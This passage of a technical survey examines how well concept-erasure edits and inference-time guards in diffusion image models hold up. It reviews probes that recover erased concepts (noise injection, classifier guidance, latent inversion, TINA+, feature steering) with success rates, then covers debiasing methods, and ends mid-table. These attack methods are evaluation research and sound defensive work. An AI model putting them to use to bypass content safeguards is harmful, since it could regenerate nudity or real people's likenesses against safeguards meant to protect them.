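As before, P_t is the estimate of the finished image and ε_θ is the predicted noise. The new term is fresh noise ε, scaled by its usual strength σ_t and a multiplier η. Setting η = 0 adds no fresh noise, and η = 1 adds the usual amount. The probe uses six values of η from 1 to 1.85.

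With ᾱ_t = 0.50 and ᾱ_{t−1} = 0.52 again, σ_t² is about 0.037. When η = 1, the two noise terms have a combined variance of 0.48, which is exactly the level the network is trained to handle at the next step. When η = 1.85, the variance is 0.54. The latent is then noisier than it should be, and generation can reach regions it otherwise would not.

The final version of the study adds a probe that steers more directly. Lu and colleagues train a small classifier to recognise the concept in noisy latents, then adjust the latent at each step to raise the classifier's confidence:

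z_t ← z_t − s · σ_t · ∇ℓ

The loss ℓ is small when the classifier assigns a high probability to the concept being present, and s is the strength. This reverses EGLOCE's procedure and uses a purpose-built classifier instead of CLIP. The table shows how often each probe recovered the erased object. The figures for classifier guidance come from a third-party summary of the final paper by Lu and colleagues, which has none for ESD-u.

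| Edit | Added noise | Classifier guidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| ESD-u | 27.7% | – | – |
| Task Vector | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Combining classifier guidance with added noise is the strongest probe in the study for UCE and ESD-x, slightly ahead of textual inversion. For RECE and Task Vector, adding the noise makes little difference.

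The noise results need a correction for repeated attempts. For each prompt, the probe generates 24 images with different noise settings and keeps the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept. If an edit lets the object through in 2% of images, 24 independent attempts would produce it at least once for 38% of prompts. The 21.9% for UCE is therefore not comparable with its 4.4% on single images, and it doesn't show that extra noise recovers anything that repetition alone wouldn't. It does show that the edited model can still draw the object from its ordinary name. The repeated attempts also make the low figures more impressive, since STEREO produced a recognisable object for only 1.1% of prompts despite 24 attempts at each.

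The same study's comparison of samplers may matter more in practice, because a user could switch to a common sampler without intending to get around the edit. With a standard sampler that adds the usual amount of fresh noise, the erased concept appeared in 16.9% of images for UCE, 20.4% for ESD-x and 13.0% for ESD-u. If these are single images, the switch accounts for more than half of the noise probe's effect on UCE and ESD-x.

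Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that random noise gives an erased concept a positive probability of returning. Their experiments are stronger evidence, because the proof assumes that the edited model still produces traces of the concept from some latents, which is the point in question. The probability may also be too small to notice.

Another doubt about classifier guidance is that the classifier was trained on pictures of the concept, so it could be adding the object itself. Models erased with gradient ascent received the same guidance and produced the object in only 3.7% of images, which is partial evidence that the classifier can't produce it alone. Task Vector shows most clearly how testing only text inputs can greatly overstate removal. Textual inversion recovered the object in only 6.2% of its images, but classifier guidance recovered it in 30.2%.

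### What appears in the concept's place

The last test in the study applies an edit at increasing strengths, prompts the model with the erased name each time, and measures how far the CLIP vectors of the images have moved from those of the original model's images. It includes no attempt to recover the erased concept.

With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved away steadily as the edit got stronger, and they often ended up at the same substitute. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the images moved quickly at first and then hardly at all, and the substitutes varied widely. Lu and colleagues interpret the first pattern as destruction, in which the prompt still steers to one place but the model now draws the nearest thing it can. They interpret the second as avoidance, in which the prompt no longer steers anywhere in particular.

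They acknowledge that avoidance can also yield a consistent substitute. For example, UCE would produce one by design if the developer mapped "Van Gogh" to "Monet". The test therefore gives some indication of how an edit works, but is poor evidence of whether the concept is still in the weights.

The two categories fit the extremes well. With UCE and ESD-x, the concept returns under every probe, while gradient ascent stays below 7% on every probe except inpainting. For the edits in between, the result depends on the probe. STEREO resists textual inversion but not a ten-step start, and RECE resists UnlearnDiffAtk but not a five-step start. Textual inversion is not always the best probe, even for UCE and the two ESD versions. In one example with churches, both text searches failed to recover the concept, but adding noise succeeded.

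None of these probes changes the weights, so they can't show how easily further training would bring a concept back, as it did in the tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) argues for testing whether changes to the parameters can reverse an edit. It describes earlier work, including Lu's, as mostly confined to prompts, which is a little unfair to the completion and noise probes, but it correctly identifies a gap. The evidence that gradient ascent truly removes concepts would be stronger if it had also survived such a test.

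### Learned embeddings and inverted latents

Ordinary editing software already uses some of these richer inputs, for example when people learn an embedding for their own dog from a few photographs or turn a photograph back into a latent to change part of it. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such tools bring back concepts erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It used the ten object and animal classes of a standard image collection (airplane, cat, truck and so on) and three weight edits: ESD, UCE and Receler, a fine-tuning method with adversarial training. In the basic test, an object detector judged 150 images per class.

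To obtain a latent from a picture, they used *DDIM inversion*, which runs the sampler backwards:

z_{t+1} = √ᾱ_{t+1} · P_t + √(1 − ᾱ_{t+1}) · ε_θ

Inversion uses the deterministic sampling rule with t + 1 in place of t − 1. It starts from the finished picture and adds the noise the network predicts, step by step, until it reaches a noisy latent from which normal sampling roughly reproduces the picture.

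In the table, "edited" means the tester learned the embedding or inverted the picture with the edited model, which requires its weights. "Original" means the tester did this with the public Stable Diffusion 1.4 and passed the result to the edited model. The figures are the share of images that contained the erased concept. The unedited model produced the concept in 96.1% of images from ordinary prompts.

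| Input to the edited model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding, edited | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding, original | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding, original, from a slightly noisy picture | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Latent, edited, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Latent, edited, concept named | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
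| Latent, original, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent, original, concept named | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

Adversarial training can protect a model against only a narrow range of attacks, as Receler shows. Receler resists Ring-A-Bell prompts and embeddings from the original model almost perfectly. But an embedding found by searching on Receler's own model brings the concept back in 56.0% of images, and an inverted latent does so in up to 94.4%.

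Adding a little random noise to the reference picture made embeddings from the original model much more effective against ESD and UCE. Weng and colleagues attribute this to a drift in the embedding's meaning. An edit that targets the usual embedding for "cat" may miss one that differs slightly from it.

Weng and colleagues conclude from the inverted latents that current edits disrupt the link between text and image without fully removing concepts. This is very plausible for UCE, which redirects the concept's name. An empty prompt contains no name to redirect, so the edited model should behave almost like the original. It reaches 95%, about what the original model achieves with ordinary prompts, regardless of which of the two models performed the inversion. ESD scores much lower with the original model's latents (57.3%), which suggests that its training also changed what the network predicts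 without text.

These high figures are weaker evidence about the weights than they seem, because an inverted latent comes from a picture of the concept and contains most of the information needed to rebuild that picture. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) also found latents from which edited models generate erased concepts. *When a recovered image shows retained knowledge* covers the control that such results need.

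In a further test, the latents came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the edited models were versions of 1.4. With an empty prompt, the concept returned in 89.9% of images for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. For ESD and Receler, these rates are higher than with latents from version 1.4, so an attacker doesn't need the exact model that the developer started from. The rate for UCE is lower, down from 95.2%, although Weng and colleagues write that the mismatch consistently makes recovery easier.

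### Probing with the guard switched on

All ten tests, seven by Lu's team and three by Weng's, evaluate weight edits, so their recovery rates don't apply to SLD, SAFREE or other methods that leave the weights unchanged. Running the same probes with the guard switched off would only measure the original model. An informative test would keep the guard on while the probe supplies its extra input. If the concept appears, the guard doesn't protect against that probe.

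For some guards, the published formulas already determine the completion probe's result. SAFREE filters the prompt for between five and nine steps, presumably at the start of the run. If the bare model runs the first ten steps and SAFREE's step count includes them, the filter is off by the time the guarded model takes over, and it finishes the picture exactly as the bare model would. SLD's Weak preset makes no correction during the first 15 steps and uses no momentum, so the first ten steps of any guarded run are the same as the bare model's, and the probe adds nothing to the ordinary results.

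Concept Corrector has in effect already undergone this test, because generation proceeds as in the bare model until its first check. In a timing experiment by Meng and colleagues, more nudity remained the later Concept Corrector took over. An intervention on a frozen model can therefore divert an image that the bare model has begun, but it has to act early.

Saha and colleagues also tested learned embeddings with the CCE attack, a search much like textual inversion. The attack usually got past AdaVD but rarely past PARSE. SLD might fare differently from both, because textual inversion fits the embedding to the network's raw noise prediction, and SLD's safety term acts only when someone later generates a picture with that embedding.

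For inverted latents, the best evidence comes from IRECE, a training-free module that Weng and colleagues add to edited models. It intervenes once, after about 10 of 50 steps. The program adds up the cross-attention maps for the concept's name over all layers, marks the locations where the total exceeds a threshold, and replaces the latent there with fresh noise:

z_t* = (1 − M) ⊙ z_t + M ⊙ ξ

M is 1 at the marked locations and 0 elsewhere, and ξ is random noise. The edited model then continues from z_t* and must redraw the marked region. Intervening earlier disrupts the composition of the whole picture, and intervening later leaves too few steps to repair the region cleanly.

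| Latent and prompt | ESD | with IRECE | UCE | with IRECE | Receler | with IRECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, empty prompt | 92.9% | 35.1% | 94.9% | 54.5% | 94.4% | 42.2% |
| Original, empty prompt | 57.3% | 29.0% | 95.2% | 54.7% | 79.0% | 37.9% |
| Original, concept named | 39.5% | 32.1% | 34.7% | 25.7% | 28.0% | 21.1% |

In the hardest setting, IRECE lowers recovery by 40 to 58 percentage points, more than the "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract. With latents from the original model, it helps much less when the prompt names the concept. The results also vary by class. With IRECE running, an empty prompt and latents from the edited model, trucks returned in 9.3% of ESD's images and automobiles in 62.7%. For UCE, automobiles returned in 82.0%. In the example pictures, airplanes and ships mostly disappear, while cats and horses tend to be replaced by something else.

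Some images still contain the concept after IRECE overwrites the marked part of the latent with noise, even though the supplied picture no longer determines what belongs there. Either the mask missed part of the object, or the edited model regenerated the object from its surroundings. Regeneration would be stronger evidence of retained knowledge than the recovery rates without IRECE, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

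IRECE also relies on the knowledge that the edit was supposed to remove, because it locates the object using a network's attention maps for the object's name. In the main text, these maps come from the original model, but in the appendix's algorithm they come from the edited model when the attacker has access to it. If the second version produced the results, the edited models could still locate the supposedly erased concepts.

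In the hardest setting, the attacker holds the edited weights and could delete IRECE. IRECE is more useful to a hosted service that lets users upload pictures or embeddings.

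## When a recovered image shows retained knowledge

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an inverted latent already carries information about the concept, so an edited model that regenerates the concept from one may only be decoding a picture stored in the latent. In Stable Diffusion, the starting latent has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, so it can hold the whole picture. The word "church" carries almost no information about what a church looks like, so a model given only that word has to supply the rest itself.

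### Recovering an image without text

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA*, start with a picture of the erased concept generated by the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, then search for a starting latent from which the edited model regenerates that picture. The prompt is empty throughout. The recovery counts as a success if a classifier recognises the concept in the regenerated picture.

Ordinary inversion is too inaccurate to show whether a model retains a concept. If the prompt names the concept, the edit interferes with the reconstruction. Without a prompt, small errors build up because each step needs the noise prediction for a latent that hasn't been computed yet, and uses the prediction for the previous latent instead. TINA adjusts each latent until it agrees with the edited model's prediction for that same latent. For tench erased with ESD, inversion with text recovered the fish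 in 30% of cases, TINA with too few adjustments in 46%, and the full method in 70%.

The conference version of the paper calls a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that visual knowledge persists. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) also treats inversion as a way to find traces of memory, and it classifies an edit as only "short-term forgetting" if images of the concept come back.

### A network that knows nothing

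In *TINA+* (August 2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues weakened the claim after running the search on a U-Net with random weights. This network has learned nothing about Van Gogh or Taylor Swift, so every recovery is a false positive. The table gives the share of 50 target images per concept that a classifier still recognised after reconstruction.

| Search on the random network | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
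|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA, first tenth of the inversion replaced | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

A recognisable image is therefore not enough to show that a model contains knowledge of the subject shown. TINA's search, though more accurate than ordinary inversion, produced slightly more false recoveries.

A network that always predicts zero noise shows how this can happen. With ε_θ = 0, the inversion formula reduces to

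z_{t+1} = √(ᾱ_{t+1} / ᾱ_t) · z_t

If a network always predicts zero noise, each inversion step shrinks the latent slightly and each sampling step enlarges it by the same factor, so any picture is recovered perfectly. The "noise" at the end of the inversion is a faint copy of the picture. A random network doesn't predict exactly zero, but its latents also shrank during inversion when they should have grown.

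### The energy criterion

TINA+ uses this shrinkage to detect false recoveries. Its *energy* is the squared norm of the latent, ‖z_t‖², which is the sum of the squares of all its numbers. If someone adds the correct amount of random noise to a picture's latent z_0, the expected energy at step t is

m_t = ᾱ_t · ‖z_0‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) · D

where D is the number of entries in the latent. The first term is what remains of the picture. The second is the noise, whose entries have an average square of 1 before scaling. The variance is

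v_t = 2(1 − ᾱ_t)² · D + 4ᾱ_t(1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖z_0‖²

and the energy score is the distance from the expected value in standard deviations:

r_t = (‖z_t‖² − m_t) / √v_t

Suppose D is 16,384, ‖z_0‖² is 12,000 and ᾱ_t is 0.5. The expected energy is 6,000 + 8,192 = 14,192. The variance is 8,192 + 12,000 = 20,192, so the standard deviation is about 142. A latent with an energy of 10,000 is about 29 standard deviations too low. With the network that always predicts zero, the latent would have an energy of 6,000 at this step, 58 standard deviations too low.

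TINA+ adds a penalty to the search only when the energy is more than 10 standard deviations below its expected value, which here means below about 12,770. Xiang and colleagues build the penalty into the search to prevent it from producing recognisable false images, which a check afterwards would only label as invalid.

TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the inversion and adds the corresponding amount of random noise directly. The energy score is unreliable in that first tenth because the expected variation is so small that minor numerical errors are large by comparison. As the table shows, this change alone removes only some of the false recoveries.

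### Results for twelve weight edits

Xiang and colleagues tested twelve erasure methods on four tasks: nudity, Van Gogh's style, objects and celebrities. Each method was tested only on the tasks it was intended for. The table compares the success rates of TINA and TINA+ for nudity, Van Gogh and tench, where both are available.

| Edit | Nudity, TINA | Nudity, TINA+ | Van Gogh, TINA | Van Gogh, TINA+ | Tench, TINA | Tench, TINA+ |
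|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 82.4% | 86.4% | 70% | 60% | 70% | 64% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 97.9% | 100% | 72% | 70% | – | 82% |
| UCE | 82.4% | 97.5% | – | – | – | – |
| MACE | 93.0% | 93.2% | 72% | 72% | – | – |
| RECE | 80.3% | 93.2% | 74% | 72% | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 78.9% | 92.4% | 70% | 68% | – | 80% |
| SalUn | 71.1% | 73.7% | – | – | 72% | 72% |
| STEREO | 81.0% | 97.5% | 44% | 46% | 72% | 66% |
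| Ablating Concepts | – | – | 74% | 72% | – | – |
| SPM | – | – | 80% | 74% | – | 78% |
| EraseDiff | – | – | – | – | 68% | 78% |
| Scissorhands | – | – | – | – | 78% | 80% |

The criterion that eliminated the random network's recoveries hardly affected the edited models' recoveries. This is good evidence that the edited models don't reconstruct images in the same degenerate way.

The higher rates for nudity don't show that TINA+ is a stronger probe. The percentages are consistent with 142 target images in the first version and 118 in the second. For STEREO, the rate rose from 81.0% to 97.5%, but both figures correspond to 115 recovered images, so the smaller total could account for the whole rise.

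Across eight edits, TINA+ recovered churches in 89.5% of cases on average, parachutes in 88.5% and garbage trucks in 79.3%. The celebrity test covered only ESD and STEREO. After ESD, the rates were 94% to 98% for Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert. After STEREO, they were 94%, 46% and 64% respectively. All five text attacks failed every time against STEREO.

These rates depend surprisingly little on the edit. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered churches in 98% of cases after Forget-Me-Not and 4% after Scissorhands, while TINA+ recovered them in 92% and 90%. Either both edits left the knowledge of churches almost intact, or TINA+ mostly measures how well a working diffusion model can copy a picture. A success rate for the original Stable Diffusion would be a useful reference point, but the comparison covers only edited models and the random network.

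STEREO's result for Van Gogh is the best sign that the edited model contributes something to a recovered image. In the failed recoveries Xiang and colleagues show, the composition returned without the brushwork. They suggest that STEREO's adversarial training disturbed the model's knowledge of the style. General damage to the model could also explain the missing brushwork, since fine texture is hard to reconstruct and STEREO also made the model worse at generating unrelated objects in tests by Lu and colleagues.

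None of the twelve methods works only during generation. SPM trains a small added module, and the others change the model's own weights. UCE and RECE do this with a formula instead of training. If a model's weights were unchanged and a guard acted only during generation, TINA+ would test only the guard. SAFREE would have no words to filter in an empty prompt, but SLD could still intervene because it corrects the noise prediction itself.

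### Why the right energy is not enough

The energy score measures the total size of a latent's 16,384 numbers and ignores how they are arranged. In the worked example, multiplying the picture's latent by about 1.0875 would give the expected energy of 14,192, even though the result contains no noise. This latent would pass the energy test, but TINA+'s search might still reject it because it also requires each latent to be consistent with the network's predictions.

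The random-network test isn't an independent check of the criterion either, because Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty to prevent the failure they had seen in that network, then tested it on the same kind of network. A model trained without the concept is a harder case, because it can remove noise from pictures in general.

Rusanovsky and colleagues ran into a similar limitation when they measured how likely an inverted latent was to occur as random noise. This likelihood depends only on the latent's length and is highest for an all-zero latent, which produces a poor image. They therefore compared the likelihoods for pictures of erased concepts with those for everyday photographs instead of relying on absolute values.

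They also cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the scrambled picture with a model that had been edited to erase the concept of a church. After they put the regenerated patches back in order, CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10% lower than for the original picture. However, a church classifier's score fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, and the reconstruction was poor, so inversion doesn't reproduce everything equally well. The reported likelihoods imply an energy of about 17,700 for the scrambled picture's starting latent and 16,000 for the intact one's, compared with about 16,384 for random noise. TINA+ penalises only low energy, so it would not penalise the scrambled picture's starting latent.

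### Images a model was never trained on

The most relevant control comes from a paper on a different problem, *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). It used a frozen diffusion model trained only on dog faces to invert pictures of other things into latents. The model then reconstructed human faces, churches and galaxies from those latents. It had no knowledge of churches to retain, so the information about them must have come from the latents.

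The inverted latents also looked much like ordinary noise by simple geometric measures. The average distance between two latents was 607 for dogs and 611 for human faces. Such similar distances imply similar energies, with those of the faces slightly higher, so a penalty on low energy would not reject the faces while accepting the dogs. Yet a simple linear classifier could tell the two groups apart with 97% accuracy, and it reached 99% for churches and 100% for galaxies. The latents therefore carried information about the pictures that could not be inferred from their overall size.

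The dog model shows that a trained network can rebuild a kind of picture it never learned to generate. This doesn't prove that TINA+ would give false recoveries on Stable Diffusion, because the dog model works directly on pixels, has no text input, and wasn't subject to TINA+'s search or penalty. Rusanovsky and colleagues avoid the question of whether a model learned a concept by counting it as remembering any concept it can generate, whether through training or generalisation. By that definition the dog model remembers churches, so "memory" is a poor guide to what an edit failed to remove.

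Zhu and colleagues also found that the reconstructed human faces gradually turned into dogs when they added fresh noise during sampling. A model that has learned human faces should instead produce a different human face, and a better probe could use this difference to test for retained knowledge.

Xiang and colleagues could have run a similar control. They wanted to test TINA on PixArt, a diffusion transformer, but switched from tench to parachutes after finding that PixArt couldn't generate a tench. TINA+ later recovered parachutes in 42 of 50 cases after an ESD edit. If it had also recovered tench from the unedited PixArt, that would have been a strong reason not to treat recovery as evidence of retained knowledge. It wouldn't have been conclusive, since PixArt may have learned something about tench that a prompt can't bring out.

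Activations inside edited models have also been cited as evidence that the models retain erased concepts. The starting latents for tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks showed little visible grouping, but the U-Net activations they produced formed four clear clusters. But each object's latents went through the model edited to forget that object, so the clusters could partly reflect differences between the four models. The dog model's latents also show that a starting latent can look like noise and still contain detectable information about the picture.

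### Supplying less of the answer

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the edited model much less than a whole picture. They run the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model's activations, they find features that respond to the concept less strongly after the edit. They then add the original model's response on a few dozen of these features to the edited model's activations.

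The added direction is the same for every test prompt and starting noise, and the test scenes are new, so the direction can't contain the layout of a particular picture. As a control, Shi and colleagues apply the same values to randomly chosen features. The table shows how often a detector found the concept in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Concept | Bare model | UCE, concept direction | UCE, random direction | ESD-u, concept direction | ESD-u, random direction |
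|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 76% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 92% | 4% | 18% | 0% |
| Van Gogh | 68% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat | 84% | 78% | 0% | 55% | 0% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Nudity | 91% | 59% | 5% | 48% | 0% |

Unlike TINA+, this probe clearly separates the edits for some concepts. Cats and fire hydrants return easily after UCE but much less often after ESD-u. ESD's recovery rate for Van Gogh was 60% with TINA+ but is at most 12% with this probe, whichever version of ESD is used. Either the style came from the picture supplied to TINA+, or the directions used in this probe are too weak to bring it out. Shi and colleagues stress that a failed recovery applies only to the direction and strength they tested.

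The positive results also have limits. Each rate comes from whichever of two ways of choosing layers worked better on the test images, so the rates are probably somewhat too high. Some images contained only textures or parts of the concept. The random directions show that not every disturbance of the same kind works, but the concept direction still carries information from the original model, and Shi and colleagues say the edited model may be building the concept from that information.

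### What a sound probe needs

A probe for retained knowledge should be tested on a working network that lacks the knowledge. A network with random weights is a poor control because it doesn't work. A better control would be an ordinary trained model, probed with pictures of something absent from its training data, such as a cartoon character created after the data was collected. If the probe recovered the character as reliably as it recovers an erased concept, recovery would be weak evidence of what the weights contain. Models trained on filtered data are less suitable as controls for nudity, since they often learn some of it anyway.

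The bare model should be run through the same test, and both models should also be tested on pictures of unrelated things. An edited model's 90% success rate in reconstructing churches is weak evidence of retained knowledge if it reconstructs the unknown character equally well. The evidence is stronger if the bare model has a similar rate for churches, say 92%, and both models fail on the character. If the edited model did worse than the bare model on churches but not on unrelated pictures, that would suggest the edit had damaged its knowledge of churches specifically.

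Most importantly, the probe should not supply the concept's appearance itself. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* changes only the random starting noise, without using a reference picture or optimising the noise, so when the concept returns, its appearance has to come from the model. However, random noise may rarely trigger a concept that the model retains, so a failure to recover it is weak evidence of removal. Further training on related concepts can reveal more deeply hidden knowledge, also without supplying the erased concept. The erased faces that returned in the fine-tuning tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues are therefore much stronger evidence of retained knowledge than a reconstructed portrait.

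## Balancing social bias in the output, and what stays inside the network

Suppressing a concept can also shrink a bias. With the prompt "[country] body", Stable Diffusion produced nudity in more than 75% of images for Japan, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. When Schramowski and colleagues repeated the experiment with SLD's Strong preset, these shares fell to 12.0% and 9.25%, which reduced the gap from about 40 percentage points to less than 3.

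The ranking of the countries stayed partly the same with SLD. The rank correlation between the shares with and without SLD was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The true correlation may be higher, because with 100 images per country and a rate near 9%, chance shifts a country's share by about 3 points, which changes the ranking. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that SLD at this setting can't fully undo the bias, and that developers also need better training data. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out sexual images, the average share was 12% without SLD and 6% with it.

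SLD reduced nudity for every country, without specifically targeting the link between Japan and nudity, so there was little left to distribute unevenly. This works only because nudity is unwanted for all 50 countries. It would not suit someone trying to loosen the association between nurses and women, who still wants the model to draw both.

### Risk difference

A picture of a female nurse is not a failure, so no single image can show whether a model is biased in this sense. Researchers count groups in a set of images instead. The usual measure is the *risk difference*:

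RD = |Pr(a₁) − Pr(a₂)|

Here Pr(a₁) and Pr(a₂) are the shares of two demographic groups. If 100 pictures of a doctor show 80 men and 20 women, the risk difference is |0.80 − 0.20| = 0.60. Equal shares give 0, and a set that shows only one group gives 1.

The risk difference has to be calculated for each occupation before averaging. A model that draws only female nurses and only male firefighters has a risk difference of 1 for both occupations, but men and women would balance if the images were pooled. The formula also ignores direction, so 20 men and 80 women give 0.60, the same as 80 men and 20 women. Equal shares are only one possible target, and López Olmos and colleagues let the user choose the distribution.

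### Shifting who appears

One approach is to add an instruction about the person when generating each image. *BIASMAP* (Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues, 2025) describes *Fair Diffusion*, a 2023 method from Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, as alternating these instructions between groups. The alternation balances the output even if the model associates "nurse" with women as strongly as before, because the added instruction overrides that association.

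In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also classify Fair Diffusion as a prompt-based method, but they measured 6.0 seconds of extra generation time for it on Stable Diffusion 3. Adding words to a prompt takes almost no time, so the version they ran probably also makes additional noise predictions.

DeCoDi, which Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) present in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, uses SLD's guidance rule with a stereotype as the thing to avoid. The correction it subtracts is

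γ = s_b · (ε_θ(z_t, b) − ε_θ(z_t)) + s_m · ν_t

Here b is the embedding of a description of the stereotype, and the last term is SLD's momentum. The scale s_b is the same for every number in the latent, whereas SLD turns the intervention on or off for each number separately. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, and the one for nurses includes "woman", "soft features", "apron" and "lipstick".

Kupssinskü and colleagues tested DeCoDi on SDXL with one attribute per occupation: age for CEOs, race for firefighters and gender for nurses. For each occupation, they generated 200 images with DeCoDi and 200 without it. Two people labelled all 1,200 images without knowing which model had made them. The table gives the share of their labels that fell in each group.

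| Label | CEO, bare | CEO, age targeted | Firefighter, bare | Firefighter, race targeted | Nurse, bare | Nurse, gender targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.5% | 3.5% | 1.25% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 13.0% |
| White | 94.0% | 52.75% | 88.5% | 11.25% | 77.75% | 54.5% |
| Young | 1.25% | 87.5% | 68.5% | 26.5% | 71.75% | 9.75% |
| Elderly | 55.75% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.75% | 2.0% | 33.5% |

DeCoDi overshoots, turning a set of almost entirely female nurses into one that is 87% male and replacing elderly CEOs with young ones. The risk difference for nurses falls from 0.99 to 0.74, which looks like a modest improvement but doesn't show that the majority switched from female to male. A correction that always pushes away from one group has no mechanism for stopping at equal shares. Kupssinskü and colleagues acknowledge that the CEO images were about as biased as before, but in a different direction.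 The age figures are rough, because the two annotators agreed on only half of the original CEO images.

An operator could get equal shares of women and men by applying DeCoDi to about 57% of the nurse images. But the people in the guided images look much older, so most of the women would come from the unguided group, which is 72% young, and nearly all the men from the guided group, which is 10% young. The risk difference for gender would be zero, but the set would contain a new association between gender and age.

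### Steering a few layers: FairFlow

FairFlow changes activations in diffusion transformers, in which image and text tokens attend to one another in the same layers. Chen and colleagues began with causal tracing. Using the same starting noise, they ran pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race. Early in generation, they copied one layer's image activations from the second run into the first, and measured how close the picture came to the second run's. Copying brought it noticeably closer at four layers in FLUX.1-dev and six in Stable Diffusion 3 than at the others.

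For each of these layers, they learned a vector for each demographic attribute. The model stayed frozen while the search adjusted the vectors until a run with them resembled a run whose prompt named the desired group. During generation, FairFlow adds the vector c_l, multiplied by a strength α, to the image activations h_l of layer l, and then restores their original length:

h̃_l = (‖h_l‖ / ‖h_l + αc_l‖) · (h_l + αc_l)

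If h_l is (3, 4) and αc_l is (3, 0), the sum is (6, 4), whose length is about 7.21. Scaling it back to h_l's length of 5 gives about (4.16, 2.77). The operator sets the group shares by choosing how often to apply each vector.

Chen and colleagues learned the vectors from 30 occupations and tested them on 100 others, with six images per prompt. Their fairness score runs from 0 (only one group appears) to 1 (all groups appear equally often). For two groups, it equals one minus the risk difference.

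| Method | FLUX.1-dev, gender | FLUX.1-dev, race | Stable Diffusion 3, gender | Stable Diffusion 3, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 0.084 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.244 | 0.464 | 0.648 | 0.468 |
| FairFlow | 0.600 | 0.489 | 0.597 | 0.656 |

For gender, a score of 0.600 corresponds to a risk difference of 0.40, or a 70 to 30 split, so a clear imbalance remains. Fair Diffusion did better than FairFlow for gender on Stable Diffusion 3, but its images were of much lower quality, with a standard score falling from 0.749 to 0.484. FairFlow scored 0.739 and took an extra 0.056 seconds.

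The choice of layers mattered less than the causal tracing might suggest. When Chen and colleagues steered randomly chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 3, the gender score still rose to 0.430 and the race score to 0.506. These gains were about two-thirds of FairFlow's. The selected layers are good places to intervene, but the tracing doesn't show that the stereotype is only in those layers.

### How BiasMap measures attention overlap

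Chakraborty and colleagues argue that balanced output can hide a bias inside the network. Their method, BiasMap, measures how much the image regions tied to an occupation overlap with those tied to the word "gender" or "race". It also tries to separate these regions during generation.

The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 100 images for each of 20 occupations, with prompts of the form "A photo of the face of a nurse". CLIP classified the people in the images as men or women and, separately, as white, black, Hispanic or Asian.

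The prompt doesn't contain the word "gender", so the ordinary cross-attention maps don't include one for it. BiasMap therefore encodes a second text, such as "A photo of the face of a nurse and gender", and computes the cross-attention keys for its words. It compares these keys with the queries from the image that the model is generating, which produces a map for "nurse" and another for "gender" without affecting the image.

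BiasMap adds up each map over all layers, steps and attention heads, then keeps the 30% of locations with the highest values. If A and B are the two resulting regions, their overlap is

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a picture has 100 locations, so each region covers 30. If the two regions share 16 locations, they cover 44 together, and their overlap is 16 / 44 = 0.36. Two regions placed at random would share about 9 locations, for an overlap of 0.18. The *mIoU* is the average overlap over many images.

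To reduce the overlap, BiasMap replaces the hard cut-off at 30% with a gradual one, so that the overlap has a gradient. It then corrects the noise prediction at each step:

ε̂_final = ε̂ + λ · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇E(z_t)

Here ε̂ is the prediction after ordinary guidance, E is the gradual version of the overlap, and λ is the strength, set to 100. Since the sampler subtracts the predicted noise, adding the gradient moves the latent towards less overlap. EGLOCE steers the latent similarly, but uses CLIP similarity instead of overlap.

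### The results for gender and race

The table gives the main results, where lower is better in every column. ITI-GEN learns prompt embeddings from reference images of the groups. In their example of the negative-prompting test, Chakraborty and colleagues put "not male, not female" in the prompt itself instead of using a negative prompt to steer guidance.

| Method | Gender, risk difference | Gender, overlap | Race, risk difference | Race, overlap |
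|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 0.59 | 0.363 | 0.82 | 0.414 |
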